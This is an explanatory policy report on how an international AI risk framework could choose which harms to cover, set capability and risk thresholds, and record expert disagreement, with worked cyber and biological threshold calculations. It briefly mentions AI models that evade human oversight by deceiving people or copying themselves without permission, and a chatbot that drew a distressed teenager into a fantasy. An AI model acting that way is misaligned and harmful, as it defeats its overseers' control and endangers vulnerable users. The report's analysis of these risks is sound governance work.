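# An international, published AI risk framework: who sets the thresholds for government action and how expert disagreement is recorded

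## What would an international AI risk framework have to settle?

An international AI risk framework would be a set of public rules, shared by many countries, that states in advance which dangers from advanced artificial intelligence governments will guard against and at what point they will act. Governments have said since 2024 that they want shared thresholds for action. The rules would apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. The same model can write software and explain laboratory procedures, so its risks span fields that governments usually regulate separately. Companies build these models in a few countries, but people use them nearly everywhere, which is the main argument for setting the rules internationally.

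### Four decisions in a chain

An international AI risk framework has to settle which harms it covers, which model capabilities could cause them, what level of capability triggers government action, and what that action is. Each decision depends on the one before it. A government that hasn't decided which harms to address has no reason to test for one capability over another, and a threshold has no effect unless an action is attached to it.

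For cyber attacks, for example, Meta starts from the harm of a break-in, automated from start to finish, to a company network that follows the best current security practice. It then names the capability that would make this possible, which is completing complex "capture the flag" challenges (staged hacking exercises) at a professional level. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, compares this scheme with those of other developers. Someone must still decide how often a model has to succeed, and at what cost, before the result counts as a warning. Someone must also decide what follows, which could be anything from more tests to a ban on release.

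*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a later review that grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also requires a willing attacker and a vulnerable target. A government can therefore learn a good deal about a model from a higher score on a hacking test, but much less about how vulnerable its own hospitals are. The same level of capability could pose quite different risks in two countries, which complicates setting a single international threshold.

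### Kinds of threshold

A threshold for intervention is a point, fixed in advance, at which a government or developer must take a specified action. People set thresholds in different units and have not settled on common terms, so each term below has a single meaning in this report.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a society will tolerate. Aviation has a famous one. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, a figure that comes up in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion at the Paris AI summit of 2025. (The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body.)

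A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, used as a proxy for risk. For example, the AI company Magic set one at the point where a model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days (software flaws that nobody has yet patched) by at least a factor of ten.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Belfield's reason for using computation as a proxy for capability is that governments can know the size of a training run beforehand, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it. The proxy works only as long as more computation keeps producing more capability, and Belfield conceded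 that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for it.

A red line is a behaviour, use or capability that the rules forbid whatever its benefits. The workshop review traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, in which states banned the weapons instead of managing their risk.

The more directly these measures relate to harm, the harder they are to obtain. A regulator can count computation before a model exists, but the count is only indirectly related to harm. People care about the probability of a catastrophe, but no test measures it directly. Participants in the Paris discussion saw translating between such levels as a separate problem.

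### What is likely and what is tolerable

Every threshold depends on how likely the harm is, which is a question of fact, and on how much of it people will accept, which is a question of value. Suppose hydrologists estimate that when a river gauge reads four metres, the town has a one in ten chance of flooding by morning. More measurement could prove them wrong. But the mayor can't decide from their estimate alone whether to wake everyone up, because evacuation does harm too and false alarms wear out public patience. If she counts an unneeded evacuation as one twentieth as bad as a flood that catches people in bed, she should order it, because the chance of flooding is above one in twenty. If she counts it as one fifth as bad, she should wait. Two mayors who accept the same forecast can therefore choose different warning levels. In general, assuming that evacuation prevents the whole loss,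 a mayor should act when *p* > *C*/*L*, where *p* is the probability of the flood, *C* the harm from evacuating and *L* the loss from not acting.

The experts who met in Paris reached the same view of AI thresholds. They said the underlying question is how safe is safe enough, and that a precise-looking probability can hide how much of the answer is a value judgement. When two advisers disagree about releasing a model, further testing will help if they differ over the probability *p*, but not if they differ over how many deaths it is acceptable to risk for a useful technology.

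The factual half is also poorly developed for AI. The Paris participants pointed out that frontier systems are new, change constantly and do many things, so there is little accident history to calculate risk from. Some of them replied that the nuclear industry was also young when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair reason to start early, but a weaker reason to expect nuclear-style precision. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by splitting it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them. This method depends on engineers being able to list most of the ways a reactor can fail. According to the workshop review, nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose model working in an open-ended environment.

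Laws have so far tended to set numerical thresholds for severity, which is easier to specify than likelihood. California's Senate Bill 53, as the review summarises it, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The summary gives no number for likelihood, only the word "plausibly".

### The promise made in Seoul

The British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain held a second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

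The statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), singles out two sources of severe risk. These are models that give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and models that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks.

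The statement's signatories "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. They did not undertake to adopt a threshold by any date. This is weaker than the British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), which announced that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Of the four decisions in the chain, the signatories made a start on harms and capabilities, put off the level, and described the action only as "mitigations".

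Companies had promised more a day earlier, when 16 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others joined later, and the British government had added them to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), by 7 February 2025. The commitments are voluntary. According to the archived copy in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the company adequately reduces them, and set out what the company will do when a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep a risk below its threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

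The most drastic action in the Seoul documents is one that companies agreed to take against themselves, at levels they choose. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the press release that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on the thresholds where risks become severe.

### What became of it

Many of the companies produced a framework of some kind, but their thresholds do not form a common set. Jackson and colleagues examined the cyber sections of the frameworks as they stood in January 2026 and found them hard to compare. Amazon's threshold was based on help to a "moderately skilled" attacker, and Microsoft's "High" level on help to one of low to medium skill. Google referred to "sufficient uplift" towards harm "at severe scale". xAI relied for the time being on a basic policy of refusing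 dangerous requests, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had specified no cyber threshold. A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, and no one could tell which company was more careful.

Governments produced less. Ministers had hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit, nine months after Seoul. At the summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers and specialists from nuclear power and aviation to discuss thresholds. The OECD's account of the meeting ends with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, which is the fourth decision in the chain.

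In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that nobody had published a "single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds" of the kind the Seoul ministers had set as their goal. They made this observation while leading up to their own proposal, and did not systematically search government documents to confirm it. One counter-example would disprove the claim, but none seems to have appeared.

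The later evidence is indirect, but all of it suggests that common thresholds for government action remain unsettled. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes finished its first joint guidance document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents as best practice for evaluating models. Thresholds will require better measurement, but measurement alone does not set them. The workshop review, published in September, still found existing threshold definitions largely qualitative or tied to capabilities. The same month 22 countries called for mandatory checks before launch and for the exchange of data on serious incidents. They had set no common rules or penalties, as Darth Sahara (2026) noted in *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ*,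 a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. In October the AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements and hoped to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards.

In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a risk management framework within a year (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Several governments and developers also signed a Paris call on AI safety that month, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* described its enforcement as unclear. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, sought urgent international agreement on four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office lists them in *We need to draw a line in the sand*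 (2026): AI stays under human control, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can trust that AI does good. None of the four sets a threshold at which anyone must act. The office also promised that, before the next G20 meeting in Miami, the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion.

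Days later, the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager was still arguing for an international body to set AI standards, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay published in Greek as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026). People in these positions would hardly be asking for a common foundation if one were already in force. The January finding therefore very probably still held in early December 2026, although governments may have undisclosed thresholds.

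### What "published" and "open" would mean

The framework would have to publish its thresholds so that other governments could check them and developers could plan around them. It would also have to explain how each threshold was chosen, because readers could not tell from the number alone whether it came from evidence or from a bargain.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which apply to companies, are the fullest written standard from Seoul. Under them, a company should explain how it decided on each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. It would be hard to justify a lower standard for governments in an international framework. The framework would have to include published criteria for choosing harms and levels, the evidence behind each estimate of likelihood, and the reasons for treating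 a given risk as too high. Those reasons should be published separately from the evidence, so that a country can state that it accepts the estimate but disagrees about how much risk is tolerable.

A framework would have to cover expert dissent, which is absent from the commitments. According to the workshop review, experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about both how a disaster would unfold and the values of the key quantities. If a panel published a one in fifty chance of some harm when its members' estimates ran from one in five to one in ten thousand, the figure would be accurate as a summary but close to useless to a minister, who needs to know how wide the range was and why the outliers held their views. Two international bodies already review the science, the Safety Report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the UN Panel of 40 experts, but their role is to inform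 decisions, not to set thresholds.

An open process would let outsiders see a draft threshold before governments adopt it, submit evidence against it and receive a reasoned answer. The Seoul ministers named the private sector, civil society, academia and the international community as partners in finding thresholds. The experts in Paris gave a reason for involving outsiders when they warned of groupthink, since people rank risks according to their own expertise and influence.

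Some evidence cannot be made public, because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen is itself dangerous. The company commitments let a developer withhold material that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, provided that it shares the detail with "trusted actors", including its home government. But they define the home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, so they give a country where no frontier developer is headquartered no assured access to anything beyond the public version.

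## Which harms should the framework cover, and who chooses them?

The first decision is which harms to cover. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository now lists 1,600 risks, as Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University notes in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. Governments could not agree on a threshold for each, so someone has to leave most of them out. Experts have already made such a selection at least three times, for different purposes and with different results.

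### Three lists in use

The second edition of the Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts risks into three categories. "Malicious use" covers criminal content such as scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, along with manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. "Malfunctions" covers unreliable systems and loss of control. "Systemic risks" covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

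The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio explained that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's work.

The UN Panel organised its first report by subject. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented findings in seven domains:

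- AI science and its likely course;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, democracy and the information people rely on;
- culture, personal well-being and autonomy, and the safety of children;
- how organisations and governments manage AI, and how reliable it is.

These domains mix benefits with harms, so a government looking for a list of harms has to extract one.

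The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice offers a voluntary way to meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, says these cover public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being.

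| List | Includes | Omits or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues | Criminal content, manipulation, cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, unreliability, loss of control, lost work, human autonomy | Bias, environment, privacy, copyright |
| Preliminary report of the UN Panel | Cyberattack, loss of control, disinformation, abuse imagery, discrimination, surveillance, chatbot dependence, lost work, environment | Military uses; treats biological and chemical misuse mainly as a gap in the evidence |
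| EU Code of Practice, as described by CSET and ALLAI | The four risks that providers must always assess | Lost work, discrimination, abuse imagery and environment are not among the four, though some could enter through the open category |

Cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation, and biological or chemical misuse appear in some form on all three lists. A framework could start with these four harms. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and two other Panel members served as senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly.

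The word "systemic" has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for broad effects on society, such as job losses. In the EU it refers to risks specific to the most capable models, and job losses are not among the four risks that every provider must assess. Negotiators could therefore agree to cover "systemic risks" while having different risks in mind.

### Who drew up the lists

In each case experts chose the harms, within limits governments had set. The Safety Report's writers had full discretion over its content, and advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback. For the EU Code, the European Commission appointed independent experts, who spent nine months drafting the safety chapter and took comments from providers, civil society and other specialists. Under the Code, providers judge whether each risk is acceptable.

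In its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks the UN Panel for an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, with thematic briefs as the Panel "deems necessary". The resolution gives no criteria for choosing among the risks.

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting, and instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult states on "priority areas" for international governance. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 and will draw on the Panel's next annual report. The UN could then have one set of priorities from scientists and another from states. The resolution has no rule for reconciling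 them, although the Panel has said it is ready to take on tasks that member states set.

### Catastrophes only, or harms already under way?

The first argument for limiting the framework to catastrophic, cross-border harms is that governments are more likely to agree on them. Governments already differ over AI regulation, and the UN Panel found that some have passed laws with contradictory rules. Fournier-Tombs points out that they also differ in how much AI their people use and how much risk they will accept. They would probably find it easier to agree that nobody should use a model to shut down a hospital or start an epidemic, because even countries with hardly any AI users have a stake in preventing such harms.

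The case is stronger for harms that can't be reversed. A government that is slow to deal with biased hiring software can still correct it and compensate the people it harmed, but it can't undo a pandemic. The UN Panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may come too late to act on. At the launch, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This is a reason to prepare, though it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

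A short list of harms also keeps the burden on companies small. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter make this argument in a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They warned that the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. An international body with few inspectors would have the same problem.

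AI is already harming people, which is the first reason to include present harms in the framework. The UN Panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The Panel also found growing evidence that poorly designed or tested systems contribute to discrimination, often against women, children and racial minorities. Machine translation errors can endanger people who speak less common languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

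Supporters of a wider list can also dispute that a narrow one would be easier to agree on. A government whose citizens already face the harms left out has little reason to spend scarce diplomatic effort on the framework. In a foreword to the Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. Dropping present harms might help the countries that build frontier models agree with each other, but make it harder to reach agreement with other countries.

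The evidence on lost work is less settled. According to the UN Panel's summary, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found effects near zero in Denmark. The Panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. If so, lost work is a serious problem that national governments may be well placed to handle.

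The harms that concern the two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. Cyberattacks are the standard example of a future catastrophe, but they are partly a present harm because criminals already use AI in them. Abuse imagery, the standard example of a present harm, crosses borders easily. The camps disagree mainly over how to weigh a certain harm to many people against an uncertain but irreparable one, and over which harms need an international body.

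### The complaint about unexplained priorities

Within a week of the UN Panel's report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected to how it set priorities. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) said it was unclear why frontier AI and catastrophic risk were so prominent while harms from existing systems received "much thinner treatment". They noted that this emphasis matched the research agendas of some of the Panel's best-known members.

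They said they did not doubt those members' integrity, but argued that unless the Panel explains how it selected and ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis came from considered judgement or from who happened to be on the Panel. They also complained that the report smoothed over disagreements among the Panel's members. Dignum was not an opponent of the project, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

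The charge of thin treatment is debatable, since two of the seven domains deal with rights, democracy, culture and child safety, and the executive summary raises abuse imagery and deaths linked to chatbots before future catastrophes. The charge about method is stronger. The UN Panel explained its selection by saying it had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but the body of the report gives no procedure for identifying them.

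A second critic, Salvaggio (2026), blamed the Panel's definition of AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, he pointed out that the OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", while the Panel described systems that "perceive, learn and act". He traced the change to Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argued that focusing on what AI can do crowds out the question of who builds it to do so.

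His explanation is doubtful, since his own comparison shows that the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the Panel existed. Bengio also shares the chair with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, who has a different emphasis. Xinhua quoted her warning at the launch that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Still, the wording can affect which harms are put on the list. Officials may leave chatbot dependence to doctors if they think of it as something that happens to vulnerable users, whereas they have a company to regulate if they think of it as the result of that company's decision to maximise engagement.

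It is unclear whether the Panel has answered either critique directly. It had already promised in its report to publish briefs on subjects including child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The briefs would widen its coverage but would not explain how it ranks harms.

### Criteria that a panel could publish

Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish a method that covers how it selects priorities. Fournier-Tombs, writing before the Panel began work, wanted one that it could repeat each year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether risks were rising or falling. Five criteria would go a long way towards meeting both demands:

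- **Severity:** how badly the harm affects each person or place it reaches.
- **Number affected:** how many people suffer it now and how many would in a plausible bad case, given as separate figures.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can repair the damage, and how long that would take.
- **Spread across borders:** whether a failure or misuse in one country injures people in another.
- **Whether national action suffices:** whether a government acting alone could reduce the harm to a level its public would accept.

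Severity, the number of people affected and reversibility measure how much a harm matters, while spread across borders and the limits of national action measure how much countries need one another to deal with it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from treating these as one question. A government could consider lost work its worst AI problem and still leave it off an international list, because the main remedies are its own labour and tax policies. Abuse imagery has a stronger case for inclusion, because offenders can adapt an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) to produce it, and the developer can't recall the model from any country after release. A rule that covers only catastrophes would exclude abuse imagery for the wrong reason, because it ignores how much countries need one another to deal with the harm.

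The framework should give the likelihood of each harm beside these ratings. Under the EU's safety chapter, companies that are unsure how to interpret its list of risks are to consider both probability and severity. For many AI harms, a panel could estimate likelihood only as a wide range, so it should also say whether each rating is based on recorded cases, experiments or projections. National bodies know local conditions best and could supply much of the data on how many people are affected, but Fournier-Tombs warns that such reports vary in quality and that some arrive late or incomplete.

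### Two harms compared

An AI-aided cyberattack on a power grid or a hospital network would be a high-severity harm, because some patients would die without power or working equipment, and a bad case could affect everyone the network serves. Engineers and hospital staff would have to help estimate how severe an attack would be. The UN Panel offers evidence that AI capabilities are growing and that criminals are using AI, but not that AI has brought down infrastructure.

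One AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. On CyberGym, a test in which models try to reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. The same skill also helps defenders. With the help of advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

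The harm from such an attack would be only partly reversible, since engineers can restart a grid but any deaths would be permanent. The attack scores high on spread, because countries run much of the same software and an attacker can strike from abroad. National action helps but is unlikely to suffice. A government can make its hospitals patch their systems, but it may have no authority over the model's developer, and developers have so far given only selected organisations access to their strongest defensive models.

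Emotional dependence on chatbots is a very different kind of risk. The UN Panel reports that AI chatbots for therapy and companionship reach at least 24% of American adults, but the number harmed is unknown. The Panel mentions studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, but does not say what kind of interactions these were, so multiplying the two figures would not give a valid estimate of how many people are harmed.

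Harms from chatbots range from mild overreliance to death. A mother testified to the US Congress that a chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an intense fantasy and did not suggest professional help when he disclosed severe distress, before he took his own life. Chatbots can also relieve loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact. Some users will recover from an unhealthy attachment, but the Panel says that existing evidence covers only single points in time and cannot show the cumulative effect.

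Companies sell these products across borders, but one person's dependence does not spread to other countries as a software attack can. So national governments can do a good deal, and those in the global North are already debating age checks and limits on risky features for young users. But a small country has less influence over a foreign company, and its people may also get weaker protection because models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data.

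### Where judgement remains

Suppose a panel scores both harms from 0 to 4, with higher scores strengthening the case for inclusion. The scores below are invented.

| Criterion | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Chatbot dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 | 2 |
| Number affected so far | 1 | 4 |
| Irreversibility | 2 | 2 |
| Spread across borders | 4 | 1 |
| Limits of national action | 4 | 2 |

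Dependence leads cyberattack by 8 to 7 on severity, number affected and irreversibility alone. If severity counts double, cyberattack leads by 11 to 10. Cyberattack also leads, by 10 to 8 with severity counted once, if the panel counts the people a bad attack could affect instead of those affected so far, which raises that score from 1 to 4. Adding the two criteria about cooperation to the original scores puts cyberattack ahead by 15 to 11. Better data could change the scores, but nobody could use it to settle how much a possible victim should count relative to an actual one.

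Some of the scores contain value judgements too. People can agree on every fact about a lonely adult who prefers a chatbot to company and still disagree about whether any harm has occurred. Whether national action "suffices" depends on which government is acting, since the EU could probably force a change in a popular product and Eritrea probably could not.

Scientists should publish the ratings with their reasons, and governments should publish the weights they give those ratings. A harm should have to meet the two cooperation criteria to be included, because a harm that each country can handle alone doesn't need an international threshold, however grave it is. Cyberattacks on infrastructure easily meet the criteria. Chatbot dependence is a borderline case, and the best argument for including it is that smaller countries cannot deal with it alone.

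## How is a harm turned into a threshold that can be tested?

Each harm on the list has to be linked to something an evaluator can observe before the harm occurs, because governments can't wait for an epidemic to find out whether a model helps people start one. Risk modellers first describe the path that leads to the harm, then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Governments then set the level of harm they will tolerate. The modellers work out which capability would push the harm above that level, and evaluators choose a test for that capability.

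### A worked example

Suppose the harm is a deliberate epidemic. The path starts with a group that wants to cause one, continues with help from a model whose safeguards fail to block it, and ends with a successful attack. The harm that the model adds is:

**expected extra harm per year = attempts × added chance of success × damage per success × share that safeguards fail to stop**

The added chance of success is an attempt's chance of success with the model's help minus its chance without it. The last term is the share of attempts in which the attackers get that help despite refusals, account checks and monitoring.

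All the numbers in this example are invented. With 50 attempts a year, an added chance of success of 0.002 per attempt, 10,000 deaths per success and 0.1 of attempts unstopped, the result is 50 × 0.002 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 100 expected deaths a year. This is an average. The model would cause one extra successful attack about once a century, so most years would have no such deaths.

If a government will tolerate 10 expected deaths a year, it finds the capability threshold by dividing 10 by the other three terms: 10 / (50 × 10,000 × 0.1) = 0.0002. The model exceeds this threshold tenfold. The developer could bring expected deaths down to 10 by making the model less capable, or by improving the safeguards until they stop 99% of attempts instead of 90%.

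If there are only 5 attempts a year, the threshold rises tenfold, to 0.002, and the same model is exactly at the threshold. The threshold therefore depends partly on how many people want to commit mass murder, which an AI company is badly placed to know. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, recommends that bodies such as government AI security institutes supply this kind of information.

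An added chance of 0.0002 is too small to observe. Ruling out a success rate of 0.0002 with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 trials without a single success, and nobody can stage complete attacks. Evaluators therefore have to split the path to an attack into stages. Suppose that a group without AI has a 0.5 chance of making a workable plan, then a 0.1 chance of getting the materials, a 0.02 chance of producing the weapon and a 0.1 chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance of success is the product of these, 0.0001. A model that raises the chance of a workable plan to 1 adds another 0.0001, which is half the threshold. A model that instead raises the chance of production from 0.02 to 0.06 adds 0.0002, which reaches the threshold.

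The evaluation should therefore focus on production. For instance, it could compare how often volunteers complete harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with and without the model. A test of textbook knowledge might show a much larger improvement but be a poorer measure of the danger.

### What aviation can count

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours looks like a model for AI thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulation similarly treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

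Engineers calculate the aviation figure from the failure rates of parts, because a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of flying, is too long to test directly. Flight records then help them find errors in their calculations. AI evaluators can test stages of an attack in much the same way, but they have few comparable records, and attackers, unlike metal fatigue, adapt to safeguards.

Flight-hours also give regulators a unit of exposure. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the choice of unit affects how much total risk a threshold allows. If governments allowed 10 expected deaths a year per model, ten models with separate risks could add up to 100. Caputo and colleagues similarly note that society accepts the risk from all the companies together, while most discussion is about each company's own process.

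### A common threshold for cyber attacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive minimum thresholds that all companies could share for cyber attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. For the first two, which are kinds of misuse, they use almost the same formula as above. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They add up the results and scale the total by how widely the company releases the model.

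The calculation for cyber attacks starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this among ten types of attack and estimates how much damage a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add. For ransomware attacks that take over a large company's network, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of damage per success. It also assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed. The added damage is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface.

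The table shows how their estimate of added harm, in billions of dollars a year, varies with the release conditions and the starting figure for cybercrime.

| Who can use the model | Starting from $100 billion | From $500 billion | From $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone, through a public interface | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
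| Vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The company's own staff | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the $1 billion damage figure in California's Senate Bill 53, although they acknowledge that the law refers to a single incident while their totals cover a whole year. To keep the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

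The starting figure comes from outside research, but the division into types, the extra attempts and the effects of the release conditions are the paper's own assumptions. The finding about public access would hold despite large errors, because the central estimate would have to be almost 70 times too high before the harm fell below $1 billion. The finding about vetted customers is much weaker because it depends on an untested assumption that vetting removes more than 99% of the exposure.

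The estimate could be too high because it leaves out AI's help to defenders, though the paper calculates that $30.7 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled three quarters of the harm from phishing and other low-skill attacks. It could also be too low, because it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attacks. If AI also raised the success rate of existing ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, ransomware would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

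A model crosses the proposed threshold by completing a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network using no more than 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model processes). Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while the earlier models never did. Both would have crossed a shared threshold in April 2026, when only OpenAI had its own cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues chose this point because it marks a visible change in what models can do. They did not derive it from the dollar estimates of harm, and they would keep it even if those estimates changed.

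That makes the threshold easy to defend, but the last steps of the derivation are missing. The paper estimates that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year if the public had access to it, mostly through phishing and similar crimes. A threshold derived from $1 billion of harm would therefore have to come much earlier, and evaluators would need a different test to detect when a model reaches it.

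The statistical rule also needs work. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the specified Clopper–Pearson interval, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Requiring it to exceed 5% would solve the problem. Mythos Preview would then cross the threshold and GPT-5.5 would not, based on ten runs each. Ten runs can also miss a real capability, since a model with a 5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing all ten.

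### Why biology has no threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply together the chances of success at each stage. Models already help a great deal with information. The leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 22% for human experts. But several stages still depend mainly on physical access or hands-on skill, and much better planning does little for an attacker who cannot complete one of those stages.

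Trials that cover more of the path show less dramatic results. Anthropic measured how much its models improved the protocols that participants wrote, and decided in advance to treat a doubled score as a warning. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise.

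A usable test would have to be too hard for current models to reach the top score, be validated by outsiders and cover the whole path. Anterola and colleagues found no test that meets all three conditions. There is also no record to check estimates against, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the figures for attempts, success rate and deaths are all hypothetical.

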